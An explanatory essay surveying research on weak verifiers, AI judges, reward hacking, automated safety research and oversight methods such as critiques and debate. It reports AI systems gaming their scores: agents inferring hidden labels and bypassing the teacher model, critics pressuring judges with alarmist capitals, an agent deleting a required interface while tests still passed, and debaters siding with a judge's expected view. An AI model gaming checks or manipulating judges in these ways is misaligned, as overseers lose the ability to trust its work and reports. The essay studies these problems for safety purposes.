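Weak software tests are checkers, but they can fail as badly as a judge of taste. Suppose a model attempts 100 programming problems. On half of them, each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct. It can't solve the others, but each of its wrong attempts at those has a 5% chance of passing the tests. If the model keeps trying until something passes, the results look like this:

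| Attempts allowed per problem | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 46 |

After ten attempts, the model has solved almost every problem it can solve, so nearly all later acceptances are wrong. This example is made up, but Stroebl and colleagues found that when wrong answers are harmful, the best number of attempts is often fewer than ten. On two standard sets of programming problems with limited tests, weaker models also produced more wrong programs that passed, and would not match a sufficiently strong model's first attempt however often they retried. Tests can also reject correct programs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports running into imperfect tests while generating thousands of answers per problem, and describes software as a middle ground between proof checking and unstructured language tasks.

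A programmer can demonstrate any of these faults by finding an input that crashes an accepted program, and fix it by adding that input to the tests, but she can't tell how many others remain. Good tests for a simple function may be almost as reliable as a proof checker, while poor tests for a large system may be less reliable than an experienced reviewer.

A checker can also reward cheating even when it judges the answer correctly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), an essay by a researcher, points out that a program that compares answers with a key gives the same reward to a model that solved the problem as to one that stole the key. A second model could monitor for theft, which would probably catch a lot of obvious cheating, according to the essay. But the trained model would then be optimising against both the checker and the monitor, and might find ways to cheat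 that the monitor misses.

Shared faults can affect how people check formal proofs as well as how they judge taste. If everyone who reads a formal definition makes the same false assumption about it, they will all misunderstand the theorem, and the kernel can't detect their mistake.

Some faults in judges, however, are easy to demonstrate. Mahmoud and colleagues analysed 53,447 cases in which a judge had wrongly marked a criterion as met. In about a third, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. Anyone can confirm such an error by reading the answer. The weaker of their two judges made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions, so a stronger model may not remove a fault that a clearer criterion would.

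Developers can look for such faults before training begins. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to find and repair defects in rubrics before a model can exploit them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately gives a judge known biases to test how a model exploits them during training and whether a detector catches this. Changing the format of a judge's answer may also help. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the most effective of six attempts to improve a judge of code kept the same criteria but had the judge write its reasons before its score. Its exact agreement with the reference labels rose from 46.3% at the start to 51.9% after that change.

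All of these repairs require someone to know the right verdict. A doctor can say that an answer about chest pain failed to mention an ambulance, and a programmer can point to a crash. But if a judge favours the same kind of sentimental ending that its developers and their test readers enjoy, none of them will report it as a fault, and training will produce more stories that end that way.

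## Whether skill at checkable work carries over to judgement

A developer who can't build a reliable judge of stories or research plans might still hope to improve a model's judgement by training it on proofs and programs. This training could teach the model to reason well in general, and that skill could carry over to work that no program can score. People who forecast AI progress disagree about how much of it will carry over.

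In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark say that AI progress is unlikely to stall. They write that every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality, "has so far followed the same curve". They accept that the judgement of a great researcher may not come from more computing power and data, but suggest that research taste could be like explaining why a joke is funny, which AI systems failed at for a time and then became good at.

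Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, lists "assuming capabilities arrive together" among 14 common mistakes in forecasting AI. In an 80,000 Hours summary of his interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he attributes the recent leaps in mathematics and coding to training with verifiable rewards. An AI that learned to run a café by the same trial and error would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Ord says there is little theory about how a system could become superhuman at such skills. He also thinks progress may flatten out even if AI takes over much of AI research, though he is very uncertain about the timing.

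Both sides could accept that AI is currently better at checkable work. Its judgement might trail by a fixed amount of time, improve more slowly, or stop improving at a lower level. Favaro and Clark's single curve fits only a fixed delay, while Ord's argument makes slower progress or a lower plateau more likely. Wei's verifier's law supports Ord's argument for slower progress but doesn't imply a plateau. One test of one model can reveal a gap, but only a series of tests over time can show whether the gap is growing.

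### Anthropic's evidence for a single curve

One of Anthropic's measurements uses a task with easily checked results. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same correctness tests. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

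The evidence is weaker for abilities that are harder to check. Favaro and Clark say Claude's code is now roughly as good as that of Anthropic's engineers, but this is the opinion of many staff, and not all staff agree. They also report that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged whether each session had succeeded, partly by whether the user had needed to correct anything. The success rate could therefore also have risen because engineers trusted Claude more, checked its work less and so made fewer corrections.

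In a third measurement, this one of research judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude. It showed different models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

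All of these figures rose, but a 52-fold speed-up and a 13-point gain in a judge's preferences have no common scale, so they can't show that the two abilities are improving at the same rate.

### Code that passes its tests

Software allows a better comparison, because a program can test and an experienced programmer can judge the same code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried this in its *Research Update* (2025), giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed all the original programmers' tests 38% of the time.

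METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the model's pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but METR estimated that a person would still need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original programmers had spent on a typical task. None of the four included adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation, and three had problems such as bad formatting. These faults were about as common in the code that failed the tests, so passing was little guide to whether code had them, though the sample was small.

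In a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models and 47 human-written ones that their projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human-written pull requests, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. If they accepted 34% of a model's pull requests, the model would score 50%.

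Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others were just badly written.

The study offers much weaker evidence about the rate of progress. The models' scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. The models also could not revise their work after feedback, as human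 programmers normally do.

An example from *SWE-Milestone* (2026) shows why a maintainer might reject code that works. While changing a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, an AI agent deleted part of an interface that the specification required. The tests still passed because another part of the compiler happened to catch the resulting error, but the deletion would have made that part of the compiler harder to extend later.

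Some companies now try to measure what maintainers want. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describes a benchmark that more than 20 maintainers helped to build. They spent over 40 hours on each task and defined what would make a solution acceptable. The benchmark combines tests with rubrics, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that a solution scores zero if it fails any criterion marked as a "blocker". Cognition said in June 2026 that even the most capable models struggled. If developers train models on criteria like these, judged quality may start to catch up, but only on qualities that the maintainers managed to write down.

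Maintainers can also be wrong about things a program could have measured. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents made to speed up software. Of 30 changes that maintainers accepted, 18 delivered the improvement on the main test, while 9 made no significant difference or made the software slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show whether the change had worked.

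### When fewer people read the code

Comparisons like METR's depend on people willing to read the code carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company that told its developers to use AI to double their output. Output per developer had roughly doubled by the end. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

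| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company didn't undo a larger share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, according to He and colleagues. But they say their measures would miss badly organised code, which can work for years before somebody needs to change it. By the end, the company was also collecting less of the evidence that would reveal such problems, because people were commenting on a smaller share of the code.

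Public AI research projects show a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that a second person reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The median rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was about 8 points lower, but this difference disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. The rate was below 30% for contributors the researchers call "fleet operators". Only about half of that group's work had received a review in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

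Some developers want to stop human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instructions that the company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others insist that a person must remain accountable for every change. Ending human review makes sense if tests capture everything that matters about the code, but METR's maintainers often found faults that tests had missed.

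### Research with a score

Research varies even more than software in how easily people can check it. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a safety problem with a numerical score. The agents had to train a strong model using only the error-prone labels of a weaker one, much as people may someday have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The score was the share of the performance gap they recovered:

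$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

The student is the strong model, the teacher is the weak one, and the ceiling is the student's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a PGR of 0.5 means the student is right 70% of the time.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, and their work cost about $18,000. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an account of the work, says the team chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it had a single objective measure of success.

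The agents developed their methods on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and the methods partly carried over to other checkable problems. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best did well on mathematics but made the results on code worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

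The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Others worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified these entries, but they could recognise the cheating only because they understood what the score was supposed to measure.

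Wen and colleagues suggest that an automated researcher may not need taste if it can try enough different ideas, because the scores will show when an elegant idea does worse than a simple one. Variety did matter. When the agents all began without a suggested direction, they soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress. But trying many ideas is useful only if there is a way to pick out the good ones, and most research problems have no score for doing that.

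*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 trained small models to do better on several public benchmarks without losing general ability. The agents' best methods closed the gap to a perfect score by amounts ranging from 26% for flattery to 96% for exploiting a badly chosen goal. The methods also helped with all ten behaviours on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

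The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test or revise it, whereas the agents typically tried well over a hundred methods for each behaviour. The comparison is therefore better evidence that repeated testing helps than that the agents have better ideas. Some of the benchmarks also used a language model as the judge, so the agents may have learned to exploit its weaknesses, although the unseen benchmark makes this less of a worry. The study's researchers monitored 1,601 runs, found cheating in 2.4% of them and excluded that 2.4%.

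### Choosing the next experiment

Even with a score to aim for, a researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) treats this decision as one part of research taste, along with choosing problems and interpreting results. It set eight AI research tasks in which the model under test only designed experiments, and the same separate model wrote and ran the code each time.

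Researchers measured taste by how much computing time a model saved. If the best human expert needed 40 hours on a processor to reach a certain score and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2. The strongest model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

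This was still research with a fast, reliable score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore repeated four of the tasks without letting the models see their scores or how the scoring worked:

| Model | Multiplier with scores | Multiplier without scores |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Hiding the scores roughly halved the newer model's multiplier and cut the older one's slightly more. The newer model's multiplier was about 8 times the older one's with scores and about 9 times without them. This suggests that models do worse when they can't see a score, but that progress from one model to the next continues at much the same pace. The evidence is tentative, because neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks. These tasks also had a final result that someone could check, which many research questions don't.

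Jaffe and Sherburn's AI classifier found no component in the models' 540 submissions that was missing from the existing literature. It found none in the human experts' submissions either, so this doesn't show that people would have been more original. The experts were better at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied by chance, and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation.

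### Judging research proposals

No program can score a proposal for research that nobody has done. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a benchmark of judgements of such proposals by asking experienced AI safety researchers to compare ones that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The model wrote several proposals for each research question it was given. Four researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

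Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion. For the final benchmark, they also required the two scores to differ by at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals.

| Preferences compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Researchers, before discussion | 53% |
| Researchers, after discussion and with strong confidence | 68% |
| Researchers, on the final 92 pairs | 77% |
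| Claude Fable 5, on the final 92 pairs | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5, on 74 pairs from different prompts | 69% |

At first, the researchers agreed with each other little more often than chance. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, but others had misread a proposal, which discussion can correct. Agreement rose after discussion, and persuasion alone doesn't explain the increase, because Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers she hadn't talked to. But much of the increase came from leaving out the hard cases. The 77% applies to pairs of proposals where at least one researcher saw a large difference in quality, and agreement on a typical pair would be lower.

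The comparison with Fable 5 probably gives the model an advantage, because it usually saw both proposals together, whereas the 77% estimate combines scores that may come from a different person for each proposal. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

Most models performed near chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at long practical tasks such as coding. This is some of the most direct evidence against the idea that all skills rise together. But 92 pairs is a small sample. If a model is right 60% of the time, the margin of error is

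$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{92}} \approx 0.10$$

so its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%. A model that guessed would get at least 55 of the 92 pairs right about 4% of the time, and if a dozen models guessed independently, at least one of them would do that well more than a third of the time. The true uncertainty is a little larger, because one proposal can appear in up to ten pairs. It would take about 1,000 independent pairs to reduce the margin to 3 points.

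The benchmark is therefore too small to rank the models, measure how fast they are improving or show that they have reached a plateau. It does suggest that Fable 5 was worse than the researchers, since a gap of 17 points is hard to explain by chance alone.

Fable 5's result on pairs from different prompts suggests that it is weak at comparing proposals from the same prompt. If those 74 pairs are part of the 92, as seems likely, it got about 51 of them right but only about 4 of the 18 pairs from the same prompt, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models focus too much on how well each proposal answers the prompt. A proposal can answer the prompt perfectly and still be a poor use of a year. This fault might be easy to fix with training, in which case the low score would be weak evidence about what models can eventually learn.

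The benchmark also treats experienced researchers' preferences as correct. Those researchers may reject an unusual idea that would have worked, and a model that recognised its value would lose marks. *IdeaTaste* (2026) has a similar limitation because it compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that research communities went on to produce, and those papers didn't necessarily take the best approaches. The models fell well short in this comparison. They were better at finding the directions people were working on than at turning them into the concrete approaches people chose.

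### Arguments that no experiment can settle

Some safety questions depend almost entirely on argument. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combine three tests of this kind of reasoning in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. In the largest, which makes up 60% of the index, models rate 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. A model scores well if its ratings match those of experts.

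Another 20% comes from testing whether a model's beliefs are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't assign a higher probability to a company building a dangerous AI and hiding it than to the company building one at all. The last 20% comes from multiple-choice questions about decision theory, such as how an AI should act when dealing with a copy of itself. A program can score both tests, although experts had to check the questions.

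Because experts sometimes disagree about arguments, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an excellent judge would score only about 85 on the first test. The highest realistic score for the whole index is therefore

$$0.6 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 100 = 91$$

Opus 5 had the best score in August 2026, 73.6. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, "with no signs of flattening". Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision-theory questions correctly, while the best models were still well below the estimated ceiling for rating arguments. The models were thus closer to the ceiling on the test with an answer key, as Ord might have predicted, but they were also improving on the test that measured agreement with an expert. One expert, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of the arguments, so a model could raise its score by learning to share her taste.

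The steady rise is evidence against a plateau so far. It doesn't show that training on mathematics and code caused the improvement, because developers also train models on essays, human preferences and rubrics. To test for transfer, researchers would need to do something like take two copies of a model, give one extra training on checkable tasks, and compare their judgement. Fable 5 scored lower than Opus 5 on the index, despite being Anthropic's best model on many other benchmarks, so the two kinds of skill don't always rise together.

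### Automating safety research

AI companies hope to use AI for safety research, partly because AI is also speeding up the work that makes models more powerful. Safety research includes tasks with no verifier, such as predicting how future systems might cause harm. To find out whether a model is deceiving people, a researcher may have to work out what it believes and intends, with no answer key to check her conclusions against.

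Ord worries that AI will therefore speed up safety research less than it speeds up research on capabilities. *When AI builds itself* mentions a rule from computing, Amdahl's law, that shows how large the difference could be. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose AI does checkable work ten times as fast as people but doesn't help with judgement. A project to make a model faster would go about 5.3 times as fast if 90% of the work was checkable, while a safety project that was only half checkable would go about 1.8 times as fast. These shares are invented, and AI already helps with some judgement, but if AI sped up capabilities work more than safety work, there would be less time to solve safety problems before more powerful models arrived.

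Letting AI do the judging as well, to close the gap, would be risky. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, an agent that chose the wrong training method got a low score and tried something else. If an agent wrongly concluded that a new model was safe, it might get no such correction, and the people who read its report could easily make the same mistake.

Wen and colleagues want to turn more safety questions into problems with a score, and expect the design of those scores to become the main bottleneck. Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods that improve the scores, and people refine the best methods. Whoever picks a benchmark for deception has to decide whether a model that does well on it would also be honest when it could gain by lying and nobody was testing it. More benchmarks and audits can provide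 evidence, but somebody still has to judge whether the evidence is enough.

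## Methods for overseeing work that people cannot judge directly

The people who have to weigh such evidence may understand the work less well than the AI that did it. Researchers have proposed several methods to help them. Each method has people judge something different and depends on an assumption that could be false.

| Method | What people still have to judge | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
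| Formal specification | Whether the specification describes what they want | They can state what they want exactly |
| AI critiques | Whether each criticism is right | The critic finds the faults that matter |
| Debate between two AIs | Which AI has made the better case | True claims are easier to defend than false ones |
| Prover–verifier training | Whether a clearly written solution is correct | People can follow what a small model can follow |
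| Weak-to-strong training | Examples, probably with some mistakes | The AI learns what its supervisor meant and ignores her mistakes |

### Checking the question instead of the answer

If someone can state a requirement in a formal language, a proof checker can do most of the remaining checking. In *Asking the Right Question*, Brando Miranda (2026) recommends that people check the question and leave checking the answer to the machine. He shares his colleagues' complaints that AI models write faster than anyone can read, and that students are sure they have found something but can't explain why. But he argues, much as Adam Langley does about statements, that someone who relies on a Lean proof needs to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions.

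This also works for software when people can say exactly what a program must do. Suppose an AI writes a program that moves money between bank accounts. A proof that no transfer changes the total amount of money in all the accounts isn't enough, because a program that never moves any money would pass, and so would one that takes the money from the wrong customer. The bank also has to require that the payer's balance falls by the right amount, that the recipient's rises by the same amount and that no other balance changes. The kernel checks only the requirements the bank states, so if the bank leaves one out, a faulty program could still pass.

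Safety in the physical world is much harder to specify. Some researchers want to write a mathematical model of the world and a definition of safety, and then prove that an AI system is safe according to both. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of the software-testing tool Hypothesis, objects that somebody would still have to show that the model matches the real world closely enough. The talk discusses a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines for making DNA should require proof that each sequence is safe for humans. The speaker thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what much of the RNA in the human body does. Proving that the AI itself is safe looks no easier, because even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for current verification tools.

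Engineers could still write their existing rules for bridges in Lean and require a proof that each new design follows them. Anyone could then check the proof without trusting the designer. But people wrote those rules for engineers who want their bridges to stay up. An AI with the goal of making a bridge fall could search for a design that followed every rule but had a weakness the rules didn't mention. The rules also describe an idealised bridge, so a proof would not cover faults in the real one. Similarly, a proof based on a ship's circuit diagram, where the power supply never fails, would not account for a worn-out generator.

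Miranda thinks that formal languages could eventually express most of what people care about, even love. If somebody wrote a formal definition of a good short story, a program could check stories against it, but readers who disagreed about the stories would then disagree about the definition. Miranda also says that the part left for people depends on taste and on knowing what they want.

### Asking a second AI what is wrong

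When nobody can write a specification, a second AI can look for faults and a person can decide whether they are real. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier studies which found that such critiques help people notice flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invent problems. Larger models are better critics, but their work is also harder to criticise, so it isn't clear that critics will still find the faults as models improve.

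Elasky and colleagues tested critiques on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with a weaker model as the judge. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it. In some trials, another copy of the stronger model first examined the answer and said whether it agreed. This critique improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models. In those three, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Letting the two sides reply to each other added no measurable benefit beyond that of the single critique.

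In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges in those pairings also did much less checking of their own when a critic was present. They tended to report the critic's objection as evidence instead of testing whether it was true. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, developers could measure how accurate it is compared with the judge and how much checking the judge still does.

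A critique can also help a reader judge a story. If she missed the sentence that explains the ending, a critic can point to it, and she may change her mind. But if the critic calls the ending sentimental, the reader can confirm that two characters weep and embrace without agreeing that this is a fault. Critiques can therefore reduce disagreement caused by careless reading, and perhaps some caused by inexperience, but they can't settle a difference in taste.

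### How a debate narrows a dispute

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, a game in which two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. One wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole question, as long as the debaters can narrow it down to something she can settle.

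Suppose an AI says that 1,024 invoices add up to £500,000, and a second AI says that this is wrong. The judge has time to read only one invoice. The first AI has to give separate totals for the first 512 invoices and the last 512, and the judge checks that these add up to £500,000. If the overall total is wrong, the total for at least one half is wrong too, and the second AI picks that half. The first AI then splits it in the same way. After ten rounds, the two AIs are arguing about a single invoice, and the judge reads it. If the first AI was right all along, its figure for that invoice will be right too.

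This works because the second AI can always tell which half is wrong, but many arguments aren't like that. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being right. The chance that they are all right is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

An honest debater can know that her opponent's argument probably contains a mistake without being able to find it. Whichever step she challenges, the judge will almost certainly find nothing wrong with it. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

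In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a version of debate that reduces the problem by having the opponent estimate how likely each step is to be right instead of naming the wrong one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a newer version with a stronger guarantee, in which the intended way of playing is the best one whatever the opponent does. These results are theorems about idealised debaters and judges. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate would still need in order to work.

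A judge can also reach the right verdict and still form a false impression. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that an AI can choose and frame true evidence to influence what people believe about other things. A rule against false statements wouldn't prevent this.

Two AIs arguing about a short story could narrow their dispute too. One might say the story is dull, then that the second scene is the dullest, then that one line of dialogue in it is flat. The judge then has only one line to read, but she still needs taste to decide whether it is flat. Even if it is, the story might need a flat line there, perhaps because a character is hiding her grief. The quality of a story depends on how its parts work together, unlike the total of the invoices, to which each invoice contributes separately.

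### What happened when people judged debates

Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. In a typical experiment, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

In 2024 Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges find the right answer. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about early results, judges also became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, which the theory predicts. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, code and logic, using language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, on every task. But when the judge could see everything the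 debaters could, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

More recent experiments have studied people who already have an opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views about COVID-19, whether claims about the disease were true. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In both studies people gave an answer, read or took part in an exchange with AI, and answered again.

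| Study | Type of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate did better in both, but the second result is weaker than it looks. People in Carro and colleagues' debate group began below 50%, so guessing again would probably have improved their scores a little. The percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people, so the 9-point difference in their final scores could easily be due to chance.

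Consultancy is also easy to beat when the consultant has to argue for so many wrong answers. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the consultant argued against it. Real AI systems usually try to give the right answer, so a fairer question is whether debate beats simply accepting the AI's answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with an older model, GPT-3.5. On its own, the model got 75% of a set of difficult questions right, while people who could chat with it got 69% and people who could also read its arguments for both answers got 73%.

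Debate didn't help weaker AI models as consistently as it helped people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. This matters because developers who train with debate will mostly have to use AI judges, since training requires far more verdicts than people can give.

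### Training with a critic

Debate could be more useful for training models than for helping someone answer a question. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the debate version, the model wrote a solution as the solver, then criticised it as the critic. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes for "correct", and the critic's was the share for "incorrect".

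Without the critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With the critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate made up

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the difference. Two percentage points is a small gain. The stability is more valuable, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

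The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In a post about the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critiques that used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject a "catastrophic" error. When critics could write without a length limit, they won almost every time and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The researchers prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, although a short limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

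Brown-Cohen and Kenton are less worried about a dishonest critic than one might expect, because developers keep only the solver's first answer after training, and the critic's job is to attack that answer as hard as it can. In their view, people would design the rules of the debate and audit the results instead of judging individual outputs. They hope to extend the method to writing quality and taste, but have so far tried it only on mathematics.

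### Debates without a right answer

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried debate on 145 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They worked out each model's own view by asking it the same question several times in different words. They then told the model about a judge who was likely to hold the opposite view and let it choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side.

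Models won more often when they argued for their own view, which gives some support to the idea that honest debaters have an advantage. But when another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those against the writer's own view as better written. The judge also favoured whichever debater spoke second. These results don't show whether debate led to better verdicts, because nobody could calculate how many verdicts were correct.

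*Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) uses a similar method to produce a training reward for creative writing. One AI argues for the strengths of a piece, such as its originality or emotional effect, and another argues for its weaknesses, such as clichés. A third supplies good examples for comparison. This should make a judge less likely to overlook a strength or weakness, but the judge still has to decide whether an original plot makes up for clichéd prose.

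A debate about taste could also reward stories for matching the judge's preferences rather than for being good. If both debaters know that the judge likes sentimental endings, the one defending the sentimental story has an easier job, and training will make the writer more sentimental. A debater who thinks the judge has bad taste can only try to change it, because there is no number to point to as there would be in a dispute about invoices.

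### Judges who can be persuaded

Debate protects a judge only if good arguments beat persuasive tricks. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026) tested this with detective stories in which two AIs accused different suspects, one guilty and one innocent. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to include logical fallacies, impressive jargon, extra length or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's opinion. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right.

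The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so an ordinary attempt at jargon might have less effect. But training a debater to win would similarly select for tricks that work. Liu and colleagues didn't test debates in which both sides used tricks, where the effects might partly cancel out.

AI is also very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. Each debater or AI chatted by text with members of the public about a British policy question, sometimes one the debaters had chosen and spent hours researching. The debaters moved opinions by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them about 4.6 points more. In another test, AI raised more than three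 times as much money for charity as professional canvassers.

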